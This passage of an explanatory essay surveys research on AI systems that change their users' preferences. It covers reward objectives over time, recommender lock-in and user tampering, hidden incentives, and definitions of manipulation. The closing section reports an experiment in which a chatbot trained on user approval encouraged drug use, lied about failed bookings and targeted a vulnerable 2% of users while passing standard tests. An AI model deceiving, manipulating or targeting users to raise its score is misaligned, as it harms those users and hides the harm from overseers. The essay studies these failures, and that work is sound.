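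An obvious response is that the model omits whatever distinguishes the cases, such as how the change comes about. Carroll and colleagues largely agree, but doubt that designers could collect every relevant consideration from users in the form of rewards. Their framework can't directly represent a meta-preference, such as Diana's wish to be someone who exercises, because its reward functions score what happens in the world, not changes in how a person evaluates it. They suggest adding meta-preferences as an extension, which might distinguish Bob's case from Diana's if both could say in advance which changes they would welcome.

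### The reluctant poet

A system that optimizes initial reward can have a reason to change the user, even though it ignores such changes, so initial reward is less safe than Bob's case suggests. One example is the case of Derek, which Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He never gets round to it on his own, but his AI assistant could motivate him. If he becomes a poet, he will come to hate it.

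Initial reward scores every step by the preferences of ambitious Derek, who values being a poet above all. The best policy under this objective is therefore to push him into poetry and keep him there. This replaces his initial preferences with those of unhappy Derek, who gives each step −10. The objective doesn't include the later Derek's scores, so it doesn't limit how low they can go.

Real-time reward handles this case better because it counts Derek's misery while he is a poet, so the assistant leaves him alone. Under final reward, the assistant keeps Derek writing until the last step and then stops encouraging him. He drifts away from poetry, recovers his ambition and approves in retrospect of a period he hated at the time.

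Another of their examples, which they admit is rather implausible, has the same structure but involves less emotion. A man always drinks one unit of water less than he aims to. He aims for two units a day, drinks one, and scores this −1. If an AI system makes him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, he will drink two. This gets a perfect score of 0 by his original standard but −5 by his new one, which includes the anxiety.

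Derek may not have changed his mind. He could still be committed to poetry while disliking his days, just as people can dislike medical school and stay committed to it. Kanwal and Tran argue that people hold several layers of preferences at the same time: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. On that view, the designer has to choose which layer to measure as well as which moment. A system that measures Derek's daily enjoyment would learn a different R_θ from one that asks about his commitments, even on the same afternoon. The choice of layer may affect the assistant's advice to him as much as the choice of moment does.

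### How initial reward leads to lock-in

Suppose that Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the company measures his preferences. Initial reward then evaluates every step by influenced Bob's preferences, so the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracies. If he later loses interest for his own reasons, the policy is to win him back, which locks in the preferences he had when they were measured. The system scores 100 for doing so, and natural Bob's objection doesn't affect the score.

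A system can also produce lock-in by keeping the user away from experiences that would change her. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which a person and a robot make soup together. Players can put onions into pots or deliver finished soups, and doing a task makes the person like it more. Her preference for the onion task over the soup task is a number θ between 0 and 1. Each onion she puts in a pot moves θ halfway to 1, and each soup she delivers moves it halfway to 0.

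A player who starts at θ = 0 cares only about the score and about delivering soup. She wanders to the far side of the kitchen, finds nothing to do, and is about to carry an onion back because it's on her way and would help the team. Delivering the onion would move her to θ = ½, and she would begin to prefer work that involves more onions. A robot that maximises her initial reward would gain by blocking her before she drops the onion in the pot, so she would never find out that she could have liked the other job.

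Under real-time reward, the robot would interfere in the opposite direction. Each soup takes three onions, so a player who likes onions has three chances to enjoy herself for every one a soup-lover gets. The robot could therefore block the plates until a soup-lover gave up and started on onions.

Writers on AI had already used "value lock-in" to mean a whole society getting stuck with the values it held when it built powerful AI. Carroll and colleagues mean one person being held in one evaluative state while she uses one system. They note that the two kinds of lock-in could overlap if such a system were widely used for years.

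### What current training resembles

The way a company collects feedback determines which evaluative state the scores come from, even though no company writes θ into its training code. Carroll and colleagues match several common methods to their objectives, but describe the matches as approximate because each depends on simplifying the method.

The clearest match is between real-time reward and recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a sequence of recommendations. Each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment, and the system adds up the clicks. In Bob's case, such a recommender would record one bad session followed by a long run of good ones.

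On one interpretation, reward modelling resembles initial reward, because developers first collect the judgements and then use them to train the system over many steps. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose reward model is fitted to the current preferences of a user named Charlie. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the company collects his feedback, the chatbot will learn to encourage them, even if he would have come to question them within a few months.

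Training a chatbot on annotators' comparisons looks more like final reward, because the annotator judges the answers after they have affected her. An answer can therefore score well by changing how she judges, for instance by flattering her or sounding authoritative. But Carroll and colleagues also list this method under a second objective, which looks only one step ahead, so the matches between methods and objectives are loose. The evaluative state also belongs to the annotator, who is often not the user. And the judgement is final only in the sense that it comes after reading. Someone who has just read a confident plan for leaving her job, for example, judges it before she has left. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that when advice has delayed consequences, a judgement collected during the interaction can be incomplete or misleading.

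The correspondence is most useful for examining a particular product. If a company fits a reward model in March, trains a chatbot on it in April and serves that chatbot until the following March, it is judging the later conversations by the preferences users had up to a year earlier, whether or not it intended to.

### Giving recent feedback more weight

The simplest response to this delay is to keep re-estimating what users want. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) do this for chatbots by modifying direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on people's comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. They let the Bradley–Terry score depend on time, so r(A) becomes r(A, t).

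The method aims to estimate the score at the present time, T. A comparison made at time t has weight γ^(T − t − 1) in training, where γ is between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly the weight falls with age. With γ = 0.9, the newest comparisons have weight 1, those from ten steps earlier have weight 0.35, and those from 22 steps earlier have weight of about 0.1. As γ approaches 1, the method approaches ordinary DPO.

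Son and colleagues tested the method on simulated preference drift. They switched, suddenly or gradually, between two existing reward models that differed in areas such as safety and reasoning, and they used survey answers from different groups to represent changing opinion. The method clearly outperformed approaches that ignore time, and matched them when nothing had changed. This is good evidence that it can track changing preferences, although the tests did not follow real people whose preferences changed.

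Discounting older feedback limits how much data the method can use. At γ = 0.9, the weights add up to at most ten steps' worth of fresh data, however long the company has kept logs. With a smaller γ, the method follows real changes faster but is more likely to treat noise as change. It also discounts older feedback at the same rate whatever caused the change.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a model that infers a person's reward function without retraining, using a few examples of her preferences and how long she took to choose. The paper's theory and experiments support using response times to identify preferences that are new to the model. An assistant built this way could detect a change in Alice's preferences within one conversation.

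This kind of tracking still requires a choice between moments. Son and colleagues place their own method closest to initial reward and to a related objective that treats one chosen evaluation as correct. Their method treats present preferences as correct, but the model is fixed after training, so users spend the following months using a chatbot trained on what people wanted in the past. Son and colleagues also attribute drift to outside causes, such as new information, social influence, or a change in who is answering the questions. Giving recent data more weight is sensible for that kind of drift.

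Discounting older feedback works badly when the system caused the drift, because new feedback then reflects the induced preference. The discount gives less weight to the comparisons that show what Alice wanted before the assistant soothed her, and a quicker method would only adopt the induced preference sooner. Asking people more often can also change their preferences. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their preferences had been weak or uncertain beforehand.

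If the system's training takes the later updates into account, the system can raise its future scores by changing what people will say when the company next asks them, and the objective becomes real-time reward. If each version optimises only the latest estimate, as though it were permanent, the results are milder but still strange. Carroll and colleagues work out the policies for a system that replans at each step using the user's present evaluation. This system does not turn natural Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but if anything else does, it will keep him one. Derek's assistant pushes him into poetry while he is ambitious and stops once he is miserable. His ambition then returns, and the assistant starts pushing again.

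### Retraining on data the model has moved

An optimistic answer to this problem comes from research on performativity, the study of predictions that alter what they predict. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives the example of a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video. It shows videos with high predictions more prominently, which raises the time people spend on them. Let s be the part of the watch time that doesn't depend on the model, β the strength of the model's influence, and f its current prediction. Retraining on the new data then gives:

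new f = (s + β f) / (1 + δ)

δ is a penalty the company can add to keep predictions small. If β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, repeated retraining settles at s / (1 + δ − β), wherever it began. When β is the same for every video, these final predictions are proportional to s, so the ranking reflects what viewers would watch anyway. Hardt shows that a large enough penalty ensures this even when the model's influence is much stronger than the stable part.

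The result is weaker when the model influences watch time more for some videos than for others. Suppose that, without the model's influence, people would watch a tutorial for 60 seconds and a prank video for 40, with β = 0 for the tutorial and β = 0.5 for the prank. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 60 seconds for the tutorial and 40 / (1 − 0.5) = 80 for the prank. The prank ranks first, and new data keep confirming its prediction because people now do watch it for 80 seconds. Researchers call such a point performatively stable. A penalty of δ = 1 would put the tutorial first again, with predictions of about 30 seconds for the tutorial and 27 for the prank, but only by making both predictions much too low.

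Hardt also shows when a company could measure its own influence. If s and β stay constant and predictions for the prank run 40, 60, 70, the second increase is half the first, so β = 0.5 and s = 40. But the same three numbers would appear if the model had no influence and viewers had come to like pranks more for outside reasons, with s rising from 60 to 70. When both s and β can vary over time, a company can't tell the two explanations apart from one retraining history alone. It would need further assumptions or other evidence, such as data from users who had not seen the recommendations.

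The hopeful part of this theory depends on a component s that the model never affects. For watch time, s may be something like the quality of a video. It's less clear what s would be if recommendations change people's tastes and the change lasts after the recommendations stop. In the experiment on X, switching the algorithm on shifted people's opinions, and switching it off did not reverse the shift.

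*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models a lasting change of that kind. In each round, a generative model produces several candidates, the user picks one, and the next model is trained on the picks. The user's taste then moves partway towards the new model's average output.

Suppose 80% of a model's outputs are comedy and 20% are news, and the user's taste is 0.55 for news and 0.45 for comedy. She chooses between two random outputs at a time, a one-point difference in taste corresponds to a five-point difference in score, and her taste moves halfway to the model's average each round. The first retraining follows her choices and cuts comedy to 76%. But about three-quarters of what she sees is still comedy, so her taste for it rises to 0.61. From then on she picks comedy more often than news, and its share climbs to 85% and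 then 95%. If her taste had stayed fixed, the same procedure would have moved steadily towards news.

Wei and colleagues call the general pattern "winner lock-in". When training uses only users' choices, any item could become the model's only output, and one with a large enough head start will. By the end, the user's taste matches the output exactly, so a satisfaction survey would show no problem. Wei and colleagues confirmed the predicted behaviour with image generators and the small language model GPT-2, but they assumed the rule for how tastes change rather than estimating it from people. Similarly, according to *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt found in 2018 that training recommenders on data from users who had already seen recommendations made behaviour more uniform without raising users' utility.

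As a remedy, Wei and colleagues analyse mixing a fixed set of reference data into every round. With enough of it, the model and the user settle at the same point whatever the starting conditions. With a moderate setting for how sharply users choose (one point of score per point of taste), their bound guarantees that the retraining step converges only if users' picks make up less than about 0.7% of the training data. That is a worst case, and real systems may settle with a far larger share. The reference data also come from particular people at a particular time, so the designer who selects the data again decides whose evaluation, and from when, the system will keep returning to.

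## When changing the user raises the score

Recommenders can change their users' tastes as a side effect of what they show. A system can also learn to change tastes because doing so raises its score, as in Bob's case, and better training only makes it more effective at this. To work out when an objective rewards such changes, Carroll and colleagues compare what happens to the user under the system with what would have happened if the system had done nothing.

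### Influence and the incentive for it

People change anyway, so the comparison has to use probabilities. Let ξ^θ be the sequence of evaluative states a user passes through, and let π_noop be the policy that does nothing at every step. The probabilities of the different sequences under π_noop form the inaction baseline. A policy π influences the user if it changes these probabilities:

P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

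Suppose a football fan has a 30% chance of losing interest in the sport this year if she doesn't use the system. A feed influences her if it raises that chance to 50%, but also if it lowers it to 10%, because it can preserve an interest she would otherwise have lost.

An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that scores best on it influences the user. If one of the best-scoring policies does not influence her, the objective creates no incentive in this sense, because the developers could get the top score without changing her.

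The baseline is hard to define in practice. Unlike a chatbot, which can stay silent, a feed has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the inactive choice because a site that ranks posts by upvotes would show it by default, but they admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

A system can have an incentive to influence a user even if she would always prefer to be left alone. Suppose that in her usual state she gives 5 points to a step in which the system does nothing and 0 to a step in which it influences her. Once influenced, she gives 25 and 20 instead. In both states she prefers inaction by 5 points. Over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15 points under real-time reward, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Carroll and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt real-time reward. The system would be overriding a preference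 she holds in both states, though someone could reply that she is better off because she gives everything higher marks.

### What a longer horizon changes

Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether short or long optimisation horizons are safer. Carroll and colleagues reconcile them by separating three effects.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes 20 steps to talk someone out of a conviction, a system trained with a 10-step horizon can't learn to do it. A longer horizon also gives the gains from influence time to outweigh the initial loss in score, as they do from the third step on in Bob's conversion. Finally, it makes the score include negative effects that appear later, such as a user's loss of trust.

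These effects can combine so that influencing the user raises the score only at intermediate horizons. In one of their constructed cases, leaving the user alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing her earns −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by a point each time. After five steps, influence has the lower total, with 4 points to 5. It has the higher total from step 6 (10 to 6) through step 15 (19 to 15), then the lower total again at step 16 (15 to 16). A developer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 would therefore find no incentive to influence the user at either.

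### When influence always pays in the end

Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result, their Theorem 1, for a simple class of problems. The user has two evaluative states, an original one and a changed one. The problem is finite, every action has a certain outcome, and some action within the system's reach moves her to the changed state. She can't go back. (Bob can, so his case falls outside the theorem, although the same arithmetic applies to it.)

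Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step when the system follows policy π indefinitely, starting from situation s and evaluative state θ. Let s_0 be the starting situation and s′ the situation just after the influence. Suppose that for some policy π and some ε greater than 0,

r̄(π, s′, θ_changed) − max r̄(π′, s_0, θ_original) > ε

where the maximum covers every policy π′ that never changes her. Then real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. In other words, if the system can earn more per step from the changed user than it could ever earn from the original one, changing her pays once there is enough time.

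Changing the user takes a fixed number of steps, so the reward lost in doing so is also fixed. As the horizon grows, that loss shrinks toward zero in the per-step average, while an average advantage of more than ε per step keeps adding to the total. Because the problem is finite, some horizon is long enough for a policy that influences the user to outscore every policy that doesn't.

Suppose that a user with varied tastes yields 5 points per step. Narrowing her tastes takes three steps that yield 1 point each, and every later step yields 7. Over H steps the totals are:

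Leave her tastes varied: 5H

Narrow them: 3 + 7(H − 3) = 7H − 18

Narrowing scores 12 points less than leaving her alone over the first three steps and 2 points more on each step after that, so the totals are equal at nine steps, with 45 points each. At that horizon there is still no influence incentive, because one of the two best policies leaves her alone. Narrowing scores higher over any longer horizon, with 682 points to 500 at 100 steps.

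The theorem doesn't specify how long the horizon has to be. If the narrowed user yielded 5.1 points per step instead of 7, narrowing would raise the total score only after more than 123 steps. The theorem also counts distant rewards in full, whereas many reinforcement learning systems multiply a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, with γ below 1. With this discounting, if the interaction in the original example never ends, narrowing raises the total only if γ is above about 0.87. Finally, the theorem assumes that two versions of the user score on a common scale. This assumption is disputed, but a company makes it automatically when it adds up minutes watched.

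### Clickbait and the one-step objective

An obvious response is a myopic objective, which scores each action only by its reward on the current step. In the example above, a myopic system would not narrow the user's tastes, because the first narrowing step earns 1 point and the alternative earns 5.

Making the system myopic doesn't prevent harmful influence when that influence raises the score immediately. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a misleading headline gets more engagement than a news story but leaves the user disillusioned with the feed. Suppose, for illustration, that news earns 5 points and clickbait earns 7 from a user who still trusts the feed, but news earns only 2 after she has seen clickbait. The myopic system shows clickbait because it earns more at that step. Over two steps, clickbait followed by news earns 9 points and two news stories earn 10, so a system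 that looks further ahead has a reason to protect her trust.

The best two-step plan is news followed by clickbait, which scores 12 points. A system that makes a new two-step plan before every recommendation never shows the clickbait, because each new plan puts it second. If training treats each session as a separate episode with a fixed end, the system reaches the last step and shows clickbait there.

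YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues, citing a 2019 talk, report that the test succeeded. They warn that a longer horizon could also let a system learn to build addictive habits in users, a strategy that takes many steps and that a myopic system would be unlikely to find. Lengthening the horizon may therefore replace one kind of influence with another.

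### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) explains how a recommender trained only on clicks can learn to exploit its effect on users. It uses a causal influence diagram, a chart that shows which variables in a decision problem affect others.

A naive diagram would contain only the system's recommendations, its record of recent clicks and its reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans show what this leaves out by imagining two students who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, and the other saw friends in the cover photos. The system's records of them are identical, but the first student is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs another variable for the interests that the system can't observe. Once it includes them, one of the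 routes from a recommendation to a reward is:

recommendation → user's interests → later clicks → reward

A variable has an instrumental control incentive if the system's choices can affect its reward through that variable. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering learnable if some change in the user's interests would raise the expected reward. This doesn't mean that the system will learn it. They say that a system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on interests.

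Developers can't simply stop a recommender from raising its score by changing the user. Some proposed safeguards against systems that tamper with their own reward functions require that the system's observations reveal nothing about a hidden quantity. For a recommender, that quantity is the user's interests, and the clicks it learns from reveal them, so these safeguards don't apply.

To test whether a system would raise its score by changing users, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that offers each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Each click earns the system 1 point. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance of clicking on the others. In the simulation, an article from the opposing side makes partisans more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a maximum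 chance of 75%. This rule draws on experiments in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation. The researchers trained the system with a basic version of Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. This version provably converges towards the best policy.

With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which they had become more likely to click on. It learned the reverse pattern for right-wing users. With centrists, whom the rule did not affect, it recommended what they already liked. The same three phases appeared with users it had not been trained on, including one who started with a 50% chance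 of clicking on left-wing articles.

Suppose, for illustration, that each right-wing article multiplies the strong-left user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by 1.2. Four right-wing articles would then raise that chance from 40% to the 75% maximum. Showing her only left-wing articles would get an average of 12 clicks, while showing her four right-wing articles followed by 26 left-wing ones would get about 20.

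Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared their system with a simple one that recommends at random for the first third of the session and then sticks to the source with the best results so far. The simple system earned similar rewards, so they conclude that training produced a system that tampers even though safer policies were almost as good. But the simple system also influences its users. Ten random articles include about three from the opposing side, which at the rate above would raise the strong-left user's chance to about 69%. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a system would do without influencing its users' opinions.

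The simulation shows that an ordinary learning method can find a strategy that first makes users worse customers and later makes them better ones, without being told about it. The researchers built the polarisation into the simulation, so it doesn't show how often the opportunity arises elsewhere. Kasirzadeh and Evans accept that their setting is highly abstract, and suggest repeating the work with more complex users, longer sessions and the deep learning methods that large platforms use.

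### Hidden incentives and the training process

A system with a one-step objective may still exploit long-term effects because of how developers train or select it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study systems that change the distribution of their own inputs. A recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by improving its predictions or by making its users easier to predict. It can make them easier to predict by changing their interests or by driving away the unpredictable ones, which alters the population without changing anyone's tastes.

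In their terminology, an incentive is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is hidden if the learning method would not find the behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training, and revealed if it would. A system may still not pursue a revealed incentive, for example because the problem is too hard for it.

Krueger and colleagues designed small tests that reveal whether a system has found the incentive. In one, the system predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the system predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first stops varying on the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 raises the expected squared error on the second number from 1 to just over 1.25, but it removes the first number's variance, σ², from the next step's error. This reduces the total error when σ² is larger than about 0.25. In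 the other test, the system plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. A system that optimizes only for the current round should defect every time, so cooperating shows that it has found the benefit to later rounds.

Ordinary training methods passed the tests, but failure rates could be high when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training. This method runs many copies of a system in parallel, periodically replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best, and randomly alters some of their settings. Each copy still learned from one step at a time, but selection favoured copies that had benefited from their own earlier effects. Q-learning also failed some of the tests.

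They then simulated a news recommender whose users' interests shift with what they see. Population-based training produced earlier, faster and larger shifts in interests, and a larger change in the user base for the same level of performance. Like Kasirzadeh and Evans, they built the possibility of influence into the simulation, so the finding concerns what selection adds to that influence.

Companies do something similar when they run A/B tests, randomly assigning users to different versions of a system and keeping the version with the best results. Suppose neither version looks ahead, but one narrows users' tastes, with the payoffs in the earlier example. That version scores 17 points to the other's 25 in a test that lasts five steps, but 122 to 100 in a test that lasts 20, so the company adopts it after the longer test. The length of the test has become the optimisation horizon, even though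 no training code refers to the future. An A/B test is a weaker search than population-based training because it compares only a few versions and can only select influence that one of them already has.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the effect with a method they call context swapping, which rotates systems through different copies of the environment so that no system stays long enough to benefit from the changes it made. It worked in the small tests but not in the news simulation.

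Repeated retraining can lengthen the horizon in another way. Carroll and colleagues give the example of YouTube's recommender in 2016, which showed the video it predicted would lead to the longest total watch time in the session. The recommender chose one video at a time and did no planning. But total watch time also depended on which videos came next, so each prediction included the effects of the recommender's later choices. YouTube recorded the watch time from these sessions and retrained the predictor on the new records.

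This cycle has the same form as policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method that alternates between measuring the long-run results of the current policy and switching to the actions with the best measured results. If the predictions are accurate enough and users keep responding in the same way, the recommender ends up with the policy that maximises total session time. Carroll and colleagues therefore suggest treating the longest period covered by the metric as the system's real horizon. On this view, a recommender that picks single videos by their predicted effect on whether the user is still a subscriber next year has a horizon of a year. They note that the effect could be weaker because accurate predictions are hard to get, users' behaviour drifts, and platforms filter and reorder recommendations to add variety.

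### Drift without an incentive

Users' tastes can also change a lot when nothing in training rewards the change. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) represents a user's interest in an item by a number μ, positive if she likes the item and negative if she doesn't. The chance that she clicks on it is 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). A click raises μ by a small amount δ, and seeing the item without clicking lowers μ by δ.

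With δ = 0.01 and μ = 0.5, she clicks 62% of the time, so each showing raises her interest by about 0.002 on average. At μ = 2 she clicks 88% of the time, and the average rise is about 0.008. Mild interest therefore tends to grow, and it grows faster as it gets stronger. Mild dislike deepens in the same way. Suppose each change is limited in size, and strong interest tends to rise and strong dislike tends to deepen by at least some fixed amount per showing. Jiang and colleagues prove that endless repetition then drives μ to plus or minus infinity with probability 1, which they call strong degeneracy.

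Interests move to extremes however the system chooses items, as long as it keeps showing them. Jiang and colleagues compared five recommenders, each showing five items at a time for 5,000 steps. Interests moved fastest under a system given information about which items would shift them most, and next fastest under one given the user's exact current interests. Two standard methods that learn from clicks while trying out other items were slower, and random recommendation was the slowest. Under every system except the random one, the recommendations and the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the same five items.

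The simulation also included items with a negative δ. A click on one of these items lowers interest in it, so strong interest tends to fall back, which contradicts Jiang and colleagues' statement that interest in every item goes to an extreme. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) objects that the model treats users and items as independent, whereas most recommenders work by finding patterns across users and items.

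In this model, recommending at random still changes people, even though it has no objective that could reward influence. Carroll and colleagues' definition of an influence incentive deliberately covers such side effects. If a developer rewarded a system only for being unpredictable, the best policy would be to recommend at random. This would shift tastes away from the baseline, so the objective would count as creating an influence incentive. Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, it would not count as tampering, because training would produce the same random policy if recommendations had no effect on anyone. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition is better for detecting a learned strategy, while Carroll and colleagues' is better for predicting whether users will change.

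Removing the incentive would not stop this kind of drift. Jiang and colleagues mainly suggest limiting how many times a user sees any one item, which requires a catalogue that grows at least in proportion to the number of recommendations. Adding random exploration may worsen the drift, because it helps the system find the items that shift interests fastest.

### Influence and manipulation

Calling all of this manipulation would be too broad, since language tutors and personal trainers also influence people. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe manipulation along four axes:

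- incentives: whether changing the person would help the system score well;
- intent: whether the system behaves as though it were planning for that effect;
- covertness: how far the person is unaware of what the system is doing to her;
- harm: whether the influence leaves her worse off.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, quote a definition under which a system can have intent without being conscious, as long as it makes sense to describe it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender arguably meets this condition, because it shows partisans articles they dislike to get more clicks later, while Jiang and colleagues' random recommender does not. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes that lawyers could instead attribute intent based on what the designers wanted, what the product is for,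 what the user intends or what effects were foreseeable. Regulators could then act without settling what goes on inside the system, although designers' intentions are a poor guide to a strategy they didn't know the system had learned.

Researchers also disagree about whether manipulation has to be covert. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. Franklin and his co-authors agree that more covert influence is, on average, more manipulative, but they give guilt trips as an example of manipulation that isn't covert. A chatbot that tells a user how lonely it will be if she logs off is pressuring her openly.

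The axes help distinguish cases with the same payoffs. Diana's trainer and Bob's feed both have an incentive to change the user. The trainer scores low on covertness and harm if it explains what it is doing and Diana's health improves. A feed that quietly turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist scores high on both. Assessing harm still requires a view of what is good for the user.

### Whether real systems could find these strategies

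Even if all of this is right, deployed systems may not behave this way. In the simulations, a few recommendations change a user substantially. But in the experiment on X, seven weeks of an algorithmic feed had only a small effect on opinions, so the effect of any single post must be tiny and hard to separate from everything else that affects whether someone clicks. To learn this behaviour, a system would have to detect that effect, connect it to engagement weeks later and accept fewer clicks in the meantime.

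Part of this objection is sound. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* similarly argues that a system with little power over people probably lacks an incentive to change them, because it either couldn't change them or would lose more than it gained by doing so. In the theorem's terms, the changed user would be out of reach, or too little time would remain for the gains from the change to outweigh the losses.

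Noise is a weaker defence, because platforms can average it out over many users. If the standard deviation of weekly viewing time equals its mean, an A/B test with 80,000 people in each group could still detect a 1% difference between two versions, at two standard errors. The company wouldn't need to know that one version performed better because it had changed people's tastes. The YouTube test also suggests that delayed reactions can be visible in real data, since a longer horizon could discourage clickbait only if the system could learn about its later harm. However, learning to avoid losing users' trust is easier than discovering a strategy of many steps that looks bad until the end.

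Chatbots may have more power over users than feeds do, because they can adapt their words to one person during a conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites work by Shen and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden incentives measurably changed users' beliefs in the short term during everyday advice conversations. Because these chatbots already had hidden incentives, the finding doesn't establish that training on feedback would lead a chatbot to influence users in this way.

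Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it was still unknown whether real recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies. They regard clickbait, and chatbots' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as documented cases of influence that raises the score almost immediately. A lack of observed cases of slower influence gives limited reassurance, because the incentive may be present but hidden. Krueger and colleagues warn that a seemingly harmless change to the training method could reveal it, even if the objective stays the same.

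## What chatbots learn from user approval

Developers have good reasons to train chatbots on users' reactions, because users rate answers for free and their reactions reflect their own needs rather than an annotator's guess about them. But a chatbot trained this way may learn to win approval in ways that harm the people who give it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with simulated users. Later evidence comes from products that real people use, but it leaves more room for dispute about the cause.

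### Training on simulated thumbs

The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. Especially high ratings counted as a thumbs up and especially low ones as a thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot towards replies with a thumbs up and away from those with a thumbs down, collected conversations with the new version, and repeated this until ratings stopped rising. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which can learn from single answers marked good or bad. This suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, because users rarely compare two answers to the same prompt.

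Williams and colleagues built four settings in which they expected trouble:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them.
- In booking conversations, the chatbot's booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it, which could raise their later ratings.
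- In political conversations, users asked questions that revealed their opinions.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy setting, the chatbot encouraged drug use, theft and violence. It agreed with users' political views, however extreme, and left out the drawbacks of harmful choices when users asked for advice. When a booking failed, it often claimed success or tried to talk the user out of the trip by asking whether she really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The original model had almost always behaved well, except in some of the advice conversations. Nobody told the chatbot to deceive users, but its replies varied at random, users rated a few of them more highly, and training made those more common. The researchers saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times as large as the original model.

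These conversations lasted only one or two turns and harmful replies, like clickbait, were rewarded almost immediately, so the chatbot did not need a long optimisation horizon. When Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the chatbot did not become significantly more harmful.

Only some of this behaviour depends on changing the user. In the therapy setting, she already wants encouragement and the chatbot just has to supply it. When the chatbot lies about the booking, it gives her a false belief, and when it gives bad advice, it gets her to do something she will be pleased about afterwards. In both cases, her feedback clearly rewards the chatbot for altering her evaluative state.

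### Finding the 2%

Probably not every user of a therapy chatbot would reward encouragement to take drugs, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with mixed populations in which most users preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the chatbot learned to recognise those users and give them such replies, while still treating everyone else properly.

Training on user approval can reward a chatbot for targeting vulnerable users. Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable and approve only of encouragement, while the other 98% approve only of sound advice. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice wins approval from 98% of users, and one that encourages everyone wins it from 2%. To reach 100%, a chatbot has to tell the two groups apart and encourage only the vulnerable users.

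In the experiment, the chatbot could identify the users it targeted from background information at the start of the conversation, which described them as gullible or overly dependent on it. Targeting still emerged when the researchers did not describe these users as gullible, as long as something distinguished them from other users. Paid annotators are harder to target because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

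Targeting also makes the harm hard to detect. A model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original on standard tests of toxic language and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy or good advice). This was because the tests lacked the cues that triggered its harmful replies. Williams and colleagues also asked a model trained with 10% vulnerable users to write out its reasoning before answering, and it nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. They call this motivated reasoning, but warn that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answers. The safeguards they tried during training helped only partly and sometimes produced subtler manipulation.

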